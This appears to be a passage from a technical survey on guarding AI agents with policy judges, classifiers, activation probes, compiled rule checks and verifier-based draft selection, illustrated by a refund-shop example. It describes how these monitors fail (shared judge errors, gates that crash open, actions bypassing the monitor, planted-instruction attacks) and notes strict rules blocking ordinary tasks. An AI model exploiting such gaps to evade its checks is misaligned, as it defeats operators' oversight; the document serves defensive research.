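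### Judging an agent's actions

An agent's actions are harder to judge than a single answer, because each step may be harmless while the whole sequence breaks a rule. For example, an agent with a $200 limit can put five permitted items in a basket and exceed the limit with the sixth. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) introduces PolicyGuardBench to measure how well judges handle such cases. It contains about 60,000 pairs, each with one rule and a record of an agent's actions on a website. In 42.4% of the pairs, the actions break the rule.

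Safety models with fixed categories failed on this task. Llama Guard 3 scored 42.5% accuracy, which is what a model would get by calling everything a violation. Llama Guard 2 detected almost no violations. Neither model was built to enforce company rules, so an operator who installs one for that purpose will get no useful protection.

Wen and colleagues then trained PolicyGuard-4B (unrelated to the *PolicyGuard* system for documents), starting from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training raised accuracy from 69.0% to 90.1%. Without special training, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 reached 90.5%, but it took 305 milliseconds per case, compared with 22.5 for PolicyGuard-4B. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, also without special training, reached 89.6% in 51 milliseconds per case, so an operator who can accept that delay may not need to train a model.

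Score differences of about a point mean little here. A language model wrote the rules, and another labelled most of the pairs using guidelines drawn from human labels. People who relabelled 287 pairs agreed with the existing labels 89.8% of the time. A judge that scores above 90% may therefore be reproducing some of the labelling model's mistakes, which PolicyGuard-4B could have learned in training.

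Missed violations make up 90.3% of PolicyGuard-4B's mistakes. If the test set has the same share of violations as the whole benchmark, the model misses about 19% of violations and wrongly flags about 1.5% of compliant cases. That miss rate would be nearly twice that of the shop's imagined checker, which accepts 10% of bad drafts, even though the model's accuracy is 90%. The model made more errors on long sequences, and it often missed a final confirmation that the rule required.

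Operators would rather stop a violation early than find it in the log, so Wen and colleagues cut the violating records to their first one to five actions, relabelled them and tested the models again. PolicyGuard-4B's accuracy was 91.0% after one action and 81.9% after five. They attribute this to the first action often revealing the agent's intention and later preparatory steps obscuring it.

The high scores after one action could also come from models that rarely raise an alarm. Few agents break a rule with their first click, so most one-action records probably carry the label "no violation". Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters fits this explanation. It caught few violations in the full records, yet its accuracy was 90.9% after one action and only 56.9% after five. Wen and colleagues report only accuracy for this test, so high scores on very short records are weak evidence of early warning.

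PolicyGuard-4B also checked each proposed action before a web agent carried it out. It blocked 72.0% of the violating proposals and made the agent try again, adding about 0.27 seconds to a ten-step task. The share of tasks the agent completed without a violation rose from 10.2% to 16.3%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of as few as 49 tasks, with five successes before and eight after, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

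*AgentPolicyForge* gives further evidence that adding a trained judge works better than only putting the policy in the prompt. Every violation in its test set uses a tool that the agent is allowed to use, so the judge has to check the details of the call, such as the amount or the recipient. Compared with policy prompting alone, adding the judge cut the attack success rate by 40–44% and also reduced the number of legitimate calls rejected.

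### Checking while the model writes

The judge can check either the finished draft or the text as the model produces it. Checking the finished draft lets the judge assess the whole answer, but makes the user wait. Chat services usually show an answer word by word, so their checkers have to work at the same speed.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check for a narrow range of content, chiefly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are trained on examples generated from a written set of rules, the "constitution". In the original system, one classifier judged the prompt and another judged the answer as the model wrote it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the system added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations.

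Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) redesigned the classifier system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the question and answer together, because an answer can look harmless without its question. This made the check more reliable but used 50% more compute. They then added a smaller classifier that screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the larger one. The smaller classifier only escalates cases and never refuses them, so it can tolerate many false alarms.

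The last step was to replace the small classifier with a linear probe. A language model computes large arrays of numbers, called activations, for every token it writes. The probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

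Training a probe to judge unfinished text is difficult because the labels describe whole exchanges. A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same innocuous paragraph, and ordinary training would push the probe's estimate of harm for that paragraph towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues gave most weight in training to the points where the probe's estimate was highest, so it could rate the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged its output over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't stop an answer.

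In the final system, the probe runs on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score gives the probe a weight of 55% and the classifier 45%.

| System | Cost relative to the older design | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 0.036% |
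| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the older checker's compute, not the guarded model's. If the older design added about 24% to the model's compute, as the original version did, the new one adds a little under 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues ran their checker in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured a refusal rate of 5 in 10,000 queries. That rate includes both correct and mistaken refusals, so false blocks affect at most that many queries. A shop shouldn't expect a rate that low, because every refund involves its rules, while hardly any ordinary conversation comes near the subject of weapons. People also try to fool judging models, and no judge resists every attempt.

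Checking a draft while the model is still writing it suits rules about what must not appear. If the policy requires something, such as a refund message stating when the money will arrive, the judge needs the whole message before it can flag an omission. It also needs the complete payment call, because the amount or the card may come last. The shop should hold back the accompanying message until the call has been checked, or the customer may read that her refund is on its way just before the judge blocks the payment.

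Some operators release an answer first and check it afterwards. OpenAI does this in some circumstances with its internal reasoning judge, which is too slow to run on everything, and intervenes if the judge finds a problem. In other cases, it uses smaller classifiers to select which content the judge assesses. A late check may be acceptable for a chat message that the operator can delete, but it can't stop a payment that has already gone through.

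### Errors that judges share

A judge is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the model that wrote the draft. If both misread the faulty-goods clause in the same way, the judge will approve drafts it should stop. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They did so substantially more often when they had the same developer or underlying architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so choosing a strong judge from another company reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

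Even a small blind spot shared by the judge and the drafting model can let many more bad drafts through. Suppose the shop's judge normally accepts 10% of bad drafts, but a fifth of the bad drafts come from a misunderstanding it shares with the drafting model. If it accepts all of those, it accepts 28% of bad drafts overall, and the released risk in the earlier example rises from 1.2% to 3.2%. A test on another model's drafts could miss this, so the operator should measure the judge on drafts from the model it will check.

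Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula gives the same figure. With n judges and an average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

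As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, or about 4.8, so no number of such judges would match five independent ones. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes the judges share before choosing how to combine their votes.

Different types of models can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two "decision models", which are cheaper and faster at scoring text against a list of criteria. Even at high reasoning effort, the language models made nearly all the same confident errors as one of the decision models, and passing cases from one type of judge to the other helped little. Cunningham and colleagues got more benefit from combining their probe with a separate classifier. Averaging the two worked better than using either alone, and the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's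 than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. The probe was trained on largely the same examples as the classifiers, but it reads the guarded model's activations instead of the text, which may be why the combination helps.

Checking drafts with ordinary code instead is a more thorough change. *NOMOS* compared a language-model judge with code checks compiled from written airline and retail policies, and examined the 77 cases in which they disagreed. In 30 of these, the judge was wrong about facts that the transcript settled. Four times it ruled that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation window, and six times it approved a miscalculated baggage charge. The code was wrong in three cases. Another 43 cases depended on interpretation, such as whether one "yes" from the customer covers several changes, and one remained unresolved. The comparison can't reveal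 mistakes that both made, but it gives an operator good reason to check dates, amounts and card numbers with code and to use the judging model where a clause needs interpretation.

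## Turning policy clauses into executable checks

A judging model interprets the rules again for every draft, so it can get a date right in one conversation and wrong in the next. Code applies the rules the same way every time, but someone first has to translate the policy from prose into a program or a set of logical rules. This step is called compilation, and its result is a compiled check. A language model can do most of the translation. Because this is usually done only once for each version of the policy, the operator can use a strong model and have a person read the result.

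### From a clause to a program

Compilation starts by splitting sentences that contain several rules. One passage in the airline policy of τ-bench lets customers cancel within 24 hours of booking or when the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, an economy customer needs travel insurance to cancel. The passage also requires the customer to confirm explicitly. A program has to test each condition separately and then combine the results as the passage does. The shop's 30-day and 12-month limits are alternatives, so if the compiler requires every refund to pass both, the kettle refund fails the 30-day check.

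Each rule then needs a trigger and a condition. The trigger is the event that makes the check run, usually a call to a particular tool. The condition is a test that the program can calculate, so every term in it needs a source of data. In the refund shop, a call to the payment tool triggers all of these checks:

| Rule | Condition | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Bought at most 30 days ago, or faulty and bought at most 12 months ago | Order record for the date, but no field for a fault |
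| Staff approval | Amount is at most $200, or staff have approved it | Drafted call and approval record |
| Payment method | Money goes to the card or account that paid | Drafted call and order record |

Code can do everything except determine whether the kettle works, which the order record can't show. The shop could have a judging model fill in a yes/no field from the customer's message, or ask staff to inspect the kettle.

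*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolGuard, an IBM system that automates these steps. A language model reads the policy document and attaches each rule to the tools it governs. GPT-4o found 77% of the passages the researchers had linked to the airline's tools by hand, and 88% of the passages it chose were correct. When the researchers added irrelevant rules to the document, the combined score (F1) fell from 0.80 to between 0.65 and 0.73. Missed passages are a more serious problem than wrong ones, because a reviewer can delete a wrong rule more easily than notice a missing one.

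The model next writes example requests that follow each rule and others that break it, and turns them into tests before any checking code exists. In one test, a customer tries to book three seats when a mock flight database lists only two. A language model then writes the code and revises it until the code passes every test or the model runs out of attempts.

These tests catch broken code but not a misread policy, because the tests and the code come from the same reading of it. Zwerdling and colleagues therefore wrote 61 more tests by hand. The best generated code passed 82% of them when generated from the hand-made links between rules and tools, and 75% when generated from the automatic ones. Tests of permitted requests failed more often than tests of forbidden ones, because faulty code often stopped before it finished. In use, such failures would probably block permitted requests.

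ToolGuard lets an expert review the extracted rules and the finished code. The review screen shows which parts of the policy document no rule covers yet. Zwerdling and colleagues treat this review as optional, but a quarter of the hand-written tests failed, so a business that transfers money should require it.

The code runs just before each tool call. It can read the call's arguments and the conversation, and it can call tools that look up data without changing it. If the agent's call breaks a rule, the agent receives an explanation and revises its plan. Zwerdling and colleagues tested this on the 22 airline tasks in τ-bench in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The single-attempt success rate rose from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the number of tasks on which all ten attempts succeeded rose from 5 to 11. They left out the other 28 tasks, so the test doesn't show how often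 ToolGuard blocks an agent that is following the rules.

### AgentGuardUtil: closing the car windows

Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, built a similar system, AgentGuardUtil, for voice assistants in cars. It compiles the policy at the start of the first conversation that uses it and stores the result for later. The process has no step for human review.

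One clause in their example policy requires the assistant to close any window that is more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. A language model first records what kind of rule this is (an automatic action, as opposed to a prohibition or a confirmation, for instance) and which tool triggers it. A second pass produces an executable form with five parts:

| Part | Value for this clause |
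|---|---|
| Tool that reads the car's state | `get_vehicle_window_positions` |
| Fields to inspect | `window_*_position`, where * stands for any window |
| Comparison | Greater than |
| Threshold | 20 |
| Remedy | `open_close_window`, with the window's name and the position 0 |

The compiler checks the remedy against the definitions of the car's real tools. If the arguments don't fit, it discards the executable form and keeps the rule only as advice. A bad translation therefore can't force an invalid call, but the system no longer strictly enforces the clause.

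Suppose the driver asks for air conditioning and the assistant drafts a single call to turn it on. The driver's window is 25% open, the front passenger's is fully open, and the rear windows are at 0% and 10%. The first two exceed the threshold, so the engine returns two calls for the assistant to add, `open_close_window(DRIVER, 0)` and `open_close_window(PASSENGER, 0)`, along with the readings that justify them. The assistant only has to copy these calls into its next draft, whereas with a reminder to follow the window rule, it would have to work out which windows to close.

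In general, the engine calculates

missing actions = remedies for every item that breaks a rule after the draft runs − actions already taken or already in the draft

The engine simulates the draft to find what will break a rule after the draft runs. It starts from the latest reading of the windows, then applies every action since that reading and every action in the draft, in order. If it can't predict an action's effect, it marks the affected values as unknown.

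The simulation catches violations that the draft would cause. Suppose all four windows are closed and the assistant drafts two calls, one to turn on the air conditioning and one to open every window to 50%. A check against the current readings would find no violation. In the simulated state, all four windows are at 50%, so the engine requires the assistant to close them. The refund shop would need the same method if its $200 limit applied to each order instead of each payment. Two drafted refunds of $150 for the same order would each pass alone, so the check would have to add them up.

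AgentGuardUtil runs 25 other checks, called gates, in code. One rejects any identifier, such as a destination code, that has not appeared in an earlier tool result. Another rejects a reply that claims the windows are closed when no tool call has closed them.

The gates label each finding as certain or uncertain. Certain findings send the draft back for revision, while uncertain ones go to a critic, a language model that compares them with the conversation and the tool definitions and confirms or discards them. The critic can't add findings or cancel certain ones. Bouchekir and colleagues restrict it this way because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, and they don't want the decisive checks to vary. They argue that a bad answer from the critic can only discard a valid warning, but it could also confirm a mistaken one and send a good draft back.

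The system is unsuitable for payments as it stands, for two reasons. A gate that crashes produces no findings, so it lets every draft through. And if certain violations remain after the last round of revision, the model revises the draft once more and the system releases it without another check. A shop should block the payment in both cases.

Bouchekir and colleagues entered AgentGuardUtil in a competition on CAR-bench, a benchmark for in-car assistants, using Claude Opus 4.8 to write the drafts. The organisers ran it three times on each of 30 hidden tasks. It succeeded in all three trials on 16 tasks (53.3%), compared with 15 (50.0%) for the organisers' baseline, and in at least one trial on 24 tasks (80.0%), compared with 20 (66.7%). With only 30 tasks, the one-task difference could easily be chance, and the four-task difference is only weak evidence of a benefit.

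The increase in token use and response time is much clearer. Each trial used 362,000 tokens, compared with 82,000 for the baseline, and each turn took 19.2 seconds instead of 3.2, a delay that a driver would notice.

The system did best on the ten tasks in which the assistant lacks a tool or a piece of information and has to admit it. It succeeded at least once on all ten, and in all three attempts on seven. It succeeded in all three attempts on only four of the ten tasks with ambiguous requests. Code can check that the assistant asked a question and got a "yes", but not whether the question was necessary.

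### What a guarantee covers

Other systems make stronger claims about what their checks guarantee. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which enforces rules written in Datalog, a logic language first used to query databases. In *interwhen*, a language model can write checks in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs. *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) checks a robot's plan against a formal specification that comes with the task, rather than compiling a policy.

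| System | Result of compilation | Human review | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolGuard | Python checks for each tool | Optional, for both rules and code | No formal guarantee |
| AgentGuardUtil | Typed rules, some of them executable | None | No formal guarantee |
| *interwhen* | Python checks, or a Lean specification with code and proofs | A person reviews the specification | In Lean, the code matches the specification |
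| FORGE | Datalog rules, written by hand or translated by a model | The operator validates the rules before use | An action that the rules deny never runs, if the monitor sees every action and has accurate facts |
| SafeInferCom | Nothing | None described | A plan that passes satisfies the supplied specification |

In FORGE's notation, the shop's third clause would look roughly like this:

`Deny(a) :- Refund(a), Amount(a) > 200, not HasApproval(a).`

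The monitor blocks any refund over $200 that has no approval. A denial overrides any rule that would allow the action. If no rule allows or denies an action, the monitor applies the operator's chosen default.

FORGE can also enforce rules about the order of events. It records every message, tool call and result in a graph that links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Palumbo and colleagues used this to let a coding agent publish its code only if a security scan has passed since its latest edit. The agent therefore can't change the code after a scan and publish it without scanning again.

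FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action goes through the monitor and the monitor receives accurate facts. If the shop's staff software can call the payment service directly, for instance, the rule never runs on those payments. The guarantee also doesn't cover the translation of the policy from prose into rules. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and every rule comes from a requirement.

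With FORGE, the average success rate of three models on τ²-bench rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. Chance probably explains part of GPT-5.2's gain, because on the 31 airline tasks where FORGE never blocked it, the share on which all four trials succeeded still rose from 51.6% to 64.5%. FORGE typically took less than a millisecond to make a decision, and average model costs rose by less than 4%.

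In other settings, strict rules can keep an agent from completing ordinary tasks. On AgentDojo, the benchmark with planted instructions, Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to check where the details of each action came from. With GPT-4o, successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%.

An earlier version of the paper called the system the Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems. *Before the Tool Call* (2026), a paper on a competing system, reports that this version raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%. This figure is second-hand, and the current paper's per-benchmark results are a better guide.

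The Lean version of *interwhen* reduces how much a person has to read. The model writes a formal specification of each clause, code that checks a draft against it, and a proof that the code reports a violation exactly when the draft violates the specification. A person then needs to compare only the specification with the original policy. This comparison is still necessary because Lean would accept a correct proof even if the specification counted the 30 days from purchase and the shop's policy counted them from delivery.

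Bhat and colleagues report that *interwhen* raised the success rate of Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, from 32% to 87% on τ²-bench's telecom tasks. Checks compiled from the written policy alone raised it only to 42.1%. Adding rules inferred from a small number of the model's runs brought it to 71.1%. For example, the policy allowed the agent to add at most 2 GB of data, but the benchmark required exactly 2 GB. The final increase, to 87.7%, came from a small model that reads each request and lists the tool calls needed to complete it, which is closer to a task-reward check than a policy check.

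The checks in Lean reached 83.8% on the same tasks, so proving them correct reduced performance only slightly. Operators can also look through failed runs for missing rules, but they should test any rules they add on new requests, because rules drawn from a benchmark may fit it too closely.

Amazon sells a service of this kind called Automated Reasoning checks. It translates a policy document into logical rules, which the customer can inspect and edit. When a model answers a question, the service translates the answer into the same logic and tests it against the rules. The logical test is exact, but a mistake in either translation can produce the wrong verdict.

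### Checking unfinished reasoning

A check that runs before a tool call can prevent a bad action, but by then the model may have generated thousands of tokens for a plan that failed at the second step. *interwhen* and SafeInferCom therefore check the reasoning while the model is still producing it.

Checking systems have to turn loose prose into something a program can test. On puzzles such as mazes, *interwhen* starts a second copy of the model at regular intervals and asks it to list the moves so far, while the original continues. If the checking code finds an illegal move, the system discards everything written since that point and restarts the reasoning there with an explanation of the error.

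SafeInferCom looks for words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often mark a change of direction in a model's reasoning. At each one it pauses the model, has it write out its current plan on a separate branch, and sends that plan to a validator, a program that tests it against the specification. If a step breaks a rule, the model receives a description of the error and continues. If the plan is safe but incomplete, the model continues without interference. If the plan is valid, the system stops and returns it.

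Stopping early helps because models can abandon correct answers. On one set of puzzles, 84.4% of the 32-billion-parameter model's failures (27 of 32) came after it had already reached a valid plan. Xu and colleagues compared several methods on 500 planning problems in all, using versions of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025:

| Method | 14B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 54.8% | 82.8% |
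| Check finished plans, up to three rounds | 83.2% | 92.6% |
| SafeInferCom | 78.2% | 93.2% |
| SafeInferCom within each of up to three rounds | 90.8% | 98.4% |

Checking during the reasoning was not clearly better than checking finished plans, but combining the two worked better than either alone. An ordinary planning program solved all 500 problems, so the method is mainly useful where no such program exists.

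*interwhen* provides better evidence for checking early. Bhat and colleagues compared checking the reasoning with checking only the final answer, giving both approaches the same checks and up to four attempts. On mazes, checking the reasoning led to 97.9% correct answers, compared with 88.8% for checking only the answer. On a set of programming problems, the figures were 76.5% and 64.0%.

The weak point is extracting the plan from the prose. Xu and colleagues wrote out by hand the plans implied at 128 points in the reasoning, and SafeInferCom's versions agreed with theirs 87.5% of the time. A wrong extraction can send the model a misleading correction, but it can't cause SafeInferCom to return an unchecked plan as valid, because the system returns the same plan that the validator approved. Extraction is much easier with tool calls because their arguments are already in separate fields. Bhat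 and colleagues found no extraction errors in about 14,600 calls. The refund shop should therefore put its main checks at the payment call. Its drafts involve little reasoning, so it would gain little from checking them earlier.

### Where compiled checks fail

Some clauses are too vague to compile. A program can't check a rule to respond "as soon as possible" because the rule sets no measurable limit. The operator can replace it with a deadline or leave it to a judging model. Checks compiled from vague clauses tend to block outputs that should pass. Bhat and colleagues generated checks from the loosely worded list of failures in AgentSafetyBench, a benchmark of risky tasks for agents. One listed failure was using tools before obtaining the necessary information, but the list didn't define what was necessary. With the checks, the agent's safety score rose from 48.8% to 58.3%, but it became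 less helpful on tasks that it could have done safely.

Other clauses are precise but depend on facts that the system can't read. If a check in *interwhen* lacks such a fact, it returns "unknown", and the system treats the draft as compliant unless a check finds a violation. AgentGuardUtil holds the call until the assistant has used the tool that supplies the missing fact. ToolGuard sets aside rules that it can't check with the available data and records the reason for an expert to read. For a refund, holding the call is safer. If no tool can supply the fact, as with the broken kettle, the shop has to decide what evidence it will accept. It might accept the customer's word for anything under $50 and ask for a photograph above that.

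A wrong translation is harder to notice, because the code applies it consistently. FORGE's airline rules require the customer to confirm a change before the agent makes it, but they accept any earlier confirmation in the conversation, whichever booking it was for. A customer who agreed to change one flight has therefore also satisfied the check for cancelling another. The retail rules accept an earlier "yes" only for the order and details that the agent had proposed. A judging model might make the airline mistake occasionally, while the compiled rule makes it every time. But once somebody finds the error in the code, one correction fixes every later case. Operators can find such errors by reviewing each check's decisions separately, as Reddy and colleagues did with their airline gates.

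Executable checks don't enforce clauses that nobody compiled. The policies in τ²-bench tell agents to make only one tool call at a time, but Palumbo and colleagues left this clause out of their Datalog rules for FORGE. Without FORGE, agents made several calls at once in 34.5% of the airline turns that involved tools, compared with 34.0% with FORGE.

Checks that run on tool calls also miss actions that the agent should have taken but didn't. If the assistant wrongly tells the customer that her kettle is too old for a refund, it never calls the payment tool, so none of the shop's checks run. AgentGuardUtil can require a missing action, but only after the agent has called, or drafted a call to, a tool that triggers the rule. The shop needs a separate check on messages that turn a customer down. It should also list each policy clause with the check that enforces it, and send drafts governed by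 a clause without a check to a judging model or a member of staff.

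## Checking and selecting drafts by task reward

A refund of $6 for a $60 kettle would pass all the shop's policy checks. A task-reward check can catch the error. In this case, the check is ordinary code that compares the refund with the price in the order record.

### Sources of a task reward

Exact checks like this one are the most reliable, but few tasks have them. Unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, are more common but weaker. They can prove a program wrong, but a program that passes may still fail on an untested input. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes the same limit in mathematics. In a run of 20 problems, three wrong answers passed a check that tried a finite set of values, because each set left out the value that would have shown the error.

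When no test exists, a reward model can predict the score. An outcome reward model scores a whole answer, while a process reward model scores each step. Step scores are useful for agents because the system can compare possible actions before running any of them. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) does this for coding agents and also uses the scores to decide which steps to check further. A judging model can also do the scoring. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that selection improves when the judge uses a finer scale, repeats the scoring and scores criteria separately.

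The observed result of an action can also serve as a task reward, but only if a failed attempt does no harm. A coding agent can run ten versions of a program in an isolated copy of the system and keep the best one. The shop can't test a payment by sending it, so it has to score the drafted call or try it on a copy of its database.

The system can use the reward in two ways. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N drafts and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In retry-until-pass, the system releases the first draft the checker accepts, or stops after a fixed number of attempts. Retrying needs only a yes or no from the checker and often uses less compute. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that stopping at the first accepted program solved about as many programming tasks as always generating the planned number of programs, while using 5–25% less of the budget.

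### From one verifier to many

The modern form of best-of-N goes back to Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They had a GPT-3 model write 100 solutions to each of several thousand school mathematics problems, labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the labels. For each new problem, the system wrote 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier ranked highest. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell, which they attributed to the search producing wrong solutions that the verifier ranked highly.

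Models write correct answers much more often than systems pick them out. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* by having Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. Their method, Weaver, combines 33 reward models and judging models, none of which is reliable alone.

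| Choice of answer | Average correct |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Highest average score from ten reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice among the 100 | 91.9% |

A plain average of the scores does badly because poor scorers count as much as good ones. Weaver turns each score into a yes or no vote, drops the least useful scorers and estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often they agree. It needs correct labels for only about 1% of the questions, to estimate what share of the answers are right. It then weights the votes by estimated accuracy. Suppose one scorer accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so its "yes" doubles the odds that an answer is right. Another accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so its "yes" triples them. If an answer starts at even odds and both accept it, the odds become 6 to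 1, a probability of about 86%.

Multiplying the odds assumes that the judging models make mistakes independently. Hossain and colleagues found that their mistakes are often correlated, so the combined figure can overstate the certainty. Running 33 models on every draft also takes a lot of compute, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single model of 400 million parameters to imitate the combined score, and it kept about 98% of the accuracy.

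Weaver's scores work better on some tasks than on others. When Iyengar used published Weaver scores to pick answers, 86–93% of the picks were right on a mathematics benchmark but only about 43% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Picking any answer that a single judging model had accepted did better on GPQA, at 46–49%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1% on a subset of GPQA, with a newer model writing the answers, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. They also describe a refinement that groups questions by the share of answers that were right, which an operator wouldn't know for a new request. An operator should therefore test such a combination on its own labelled requests before relying on it.

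Agents' work is harder to rank than short answers. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examined the scores that a recent model, gpt-5.6-luna, gave to 180 agent runs on 36 command-line tasks, each with both successful and failed runs. The median score gap between successful and failed runs of the same task was 0.049, and the gap was below 0.02 on 14 tasks. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), which retries a failed task once and keeps the better attempt, likewise concludes that the remaining room for improvement is in choosing between attempts.

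When drafts end in a short answer, such as a refund amount, the system can add up the scores of all the drafts that agree and choose the answer with the highest total. A single draft with a mistakenly high score then has less influence than it would under best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring draft. In *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025), this weighted vote beat both a plain majority vote and best-of-N on competition mathematics with eight or more drafts.

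### Retrying with an imperfect checker

Suppose each draft is right with probability p, and the checker accepts right drafts at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, as before. A draft is accepted and right with probability p·t, and accepted and wrong with probability (1 − p)·f. Otherwise the checker rejects it and the system draws another, with the same probabilities. Whichever draw ends the process, the accepted draft is right with probability

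p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

The number of drafts, N, doesn't appear in this formula. It affects only how often the system releases anything. If s = p·t + (1 − p)·f is the chance that the checker accepts a given draft, the system releases something within N drafts with probability

1 − (1 − s)^N

The checker in the refund example accepts 95% of correct drafts (t) and 10% of incorrect ones (f). On a request that the model gets right 20% of the time, an accepted draft is right 70% of the time. On a harder request that the model gets right 2% of the time, this falls to 16%.

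| | Released | Released and right | Released and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 20%, 1 draft | 27% | 19% | 8% |
| p = 20%, up to 16 drafts | 99% | 70% | 29% |
| p = 2%, 1 draft | 12% | 2% | 10% |
| p = 2%, up to 16 drafts | 86% | 14% | 72% |

With one draft, the hard request usually ends without a release, and a member of staff can deal with it. Allowing up to 16 drafts raises the release rate from 12% to 86%, but the customer gets a wrong answer 72% of the time. An operator who looks only at the release rate might take the rise for progress.

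*Odds Law* (2026) gives the same result in a form that is easier to calculate by hand. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a draft is right by t/f, which is 9.5 here. For the hard request, this raises the odds from 1 to 49 to 9.5 to 49. For accepted drafts on that request to be right 90% of the time, t/f would have to be 441, which would require cutting f from 10% to about 0.2%.

The calculation assumes that drafts for the same request are independent and that the checker is equally likely to accept each wrong one. Real checkers may fail on particular requests. Suppose the checker accepts every wrong draft on a tenth of requests and none on the others. The average f is still 10%, and a single draft on a hard request is still released wrong about 10% of the time. But up to 16 drafts now produce a right release on 24% of hard requests and a wrong one on only 10%, because on most requests the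 checker rejects every wrong draft until a right one turns up. An operator can test which case applies by drawing several drafts for each of a set of labelled requests and checking whether the false releases are spread out or concentrated on a few requests.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes checking the same draft again from drawing a new one. Repeated checks can remove random errors but not mistakes that judges share. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine calls. On the science questions, the majority vote accepted about a quarter fewer wrong answers, and with 64 drafts the share of questions answered correctly rose by 4.8 percentage points. On the mathematics questions, the extra calls made almost no difference because a third of all the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

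### How many retries are worthwhile

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed the ceiling on resampling with real programs. They accepted programs that passed the unit tests supplied with HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks, then used much larger test sets to find out which accepted programs were right. Accepted programs from weaker models were more often wrong. Many of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made.

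Differences in difficulty also lower the value of each extra draft. Easy tasks usually pass at the first attempt, so the retries go mostly to hard ones, where a larger share of accepted drafts is wrong. Stroebl and colleagues model this with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. The model gets 87% of drafts right on the 58% of tasks that are easy and 13% right on the rest, and the tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With those values, each draft adds the following:

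| Draft | Added right releases | Added wrong releases |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55.9% of tasks | 11.0% of tasks |
| Second | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| Third | 2.8% | 3.9% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should stop after two drafts. If it does twice as much harm, even the second draft does more harm than good. In experiments with real samples, the best limit was five drafts or fewer for all four models when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good. These limits come entirely from the harm of wrong releases, because the analysis ignores the expense of computation.

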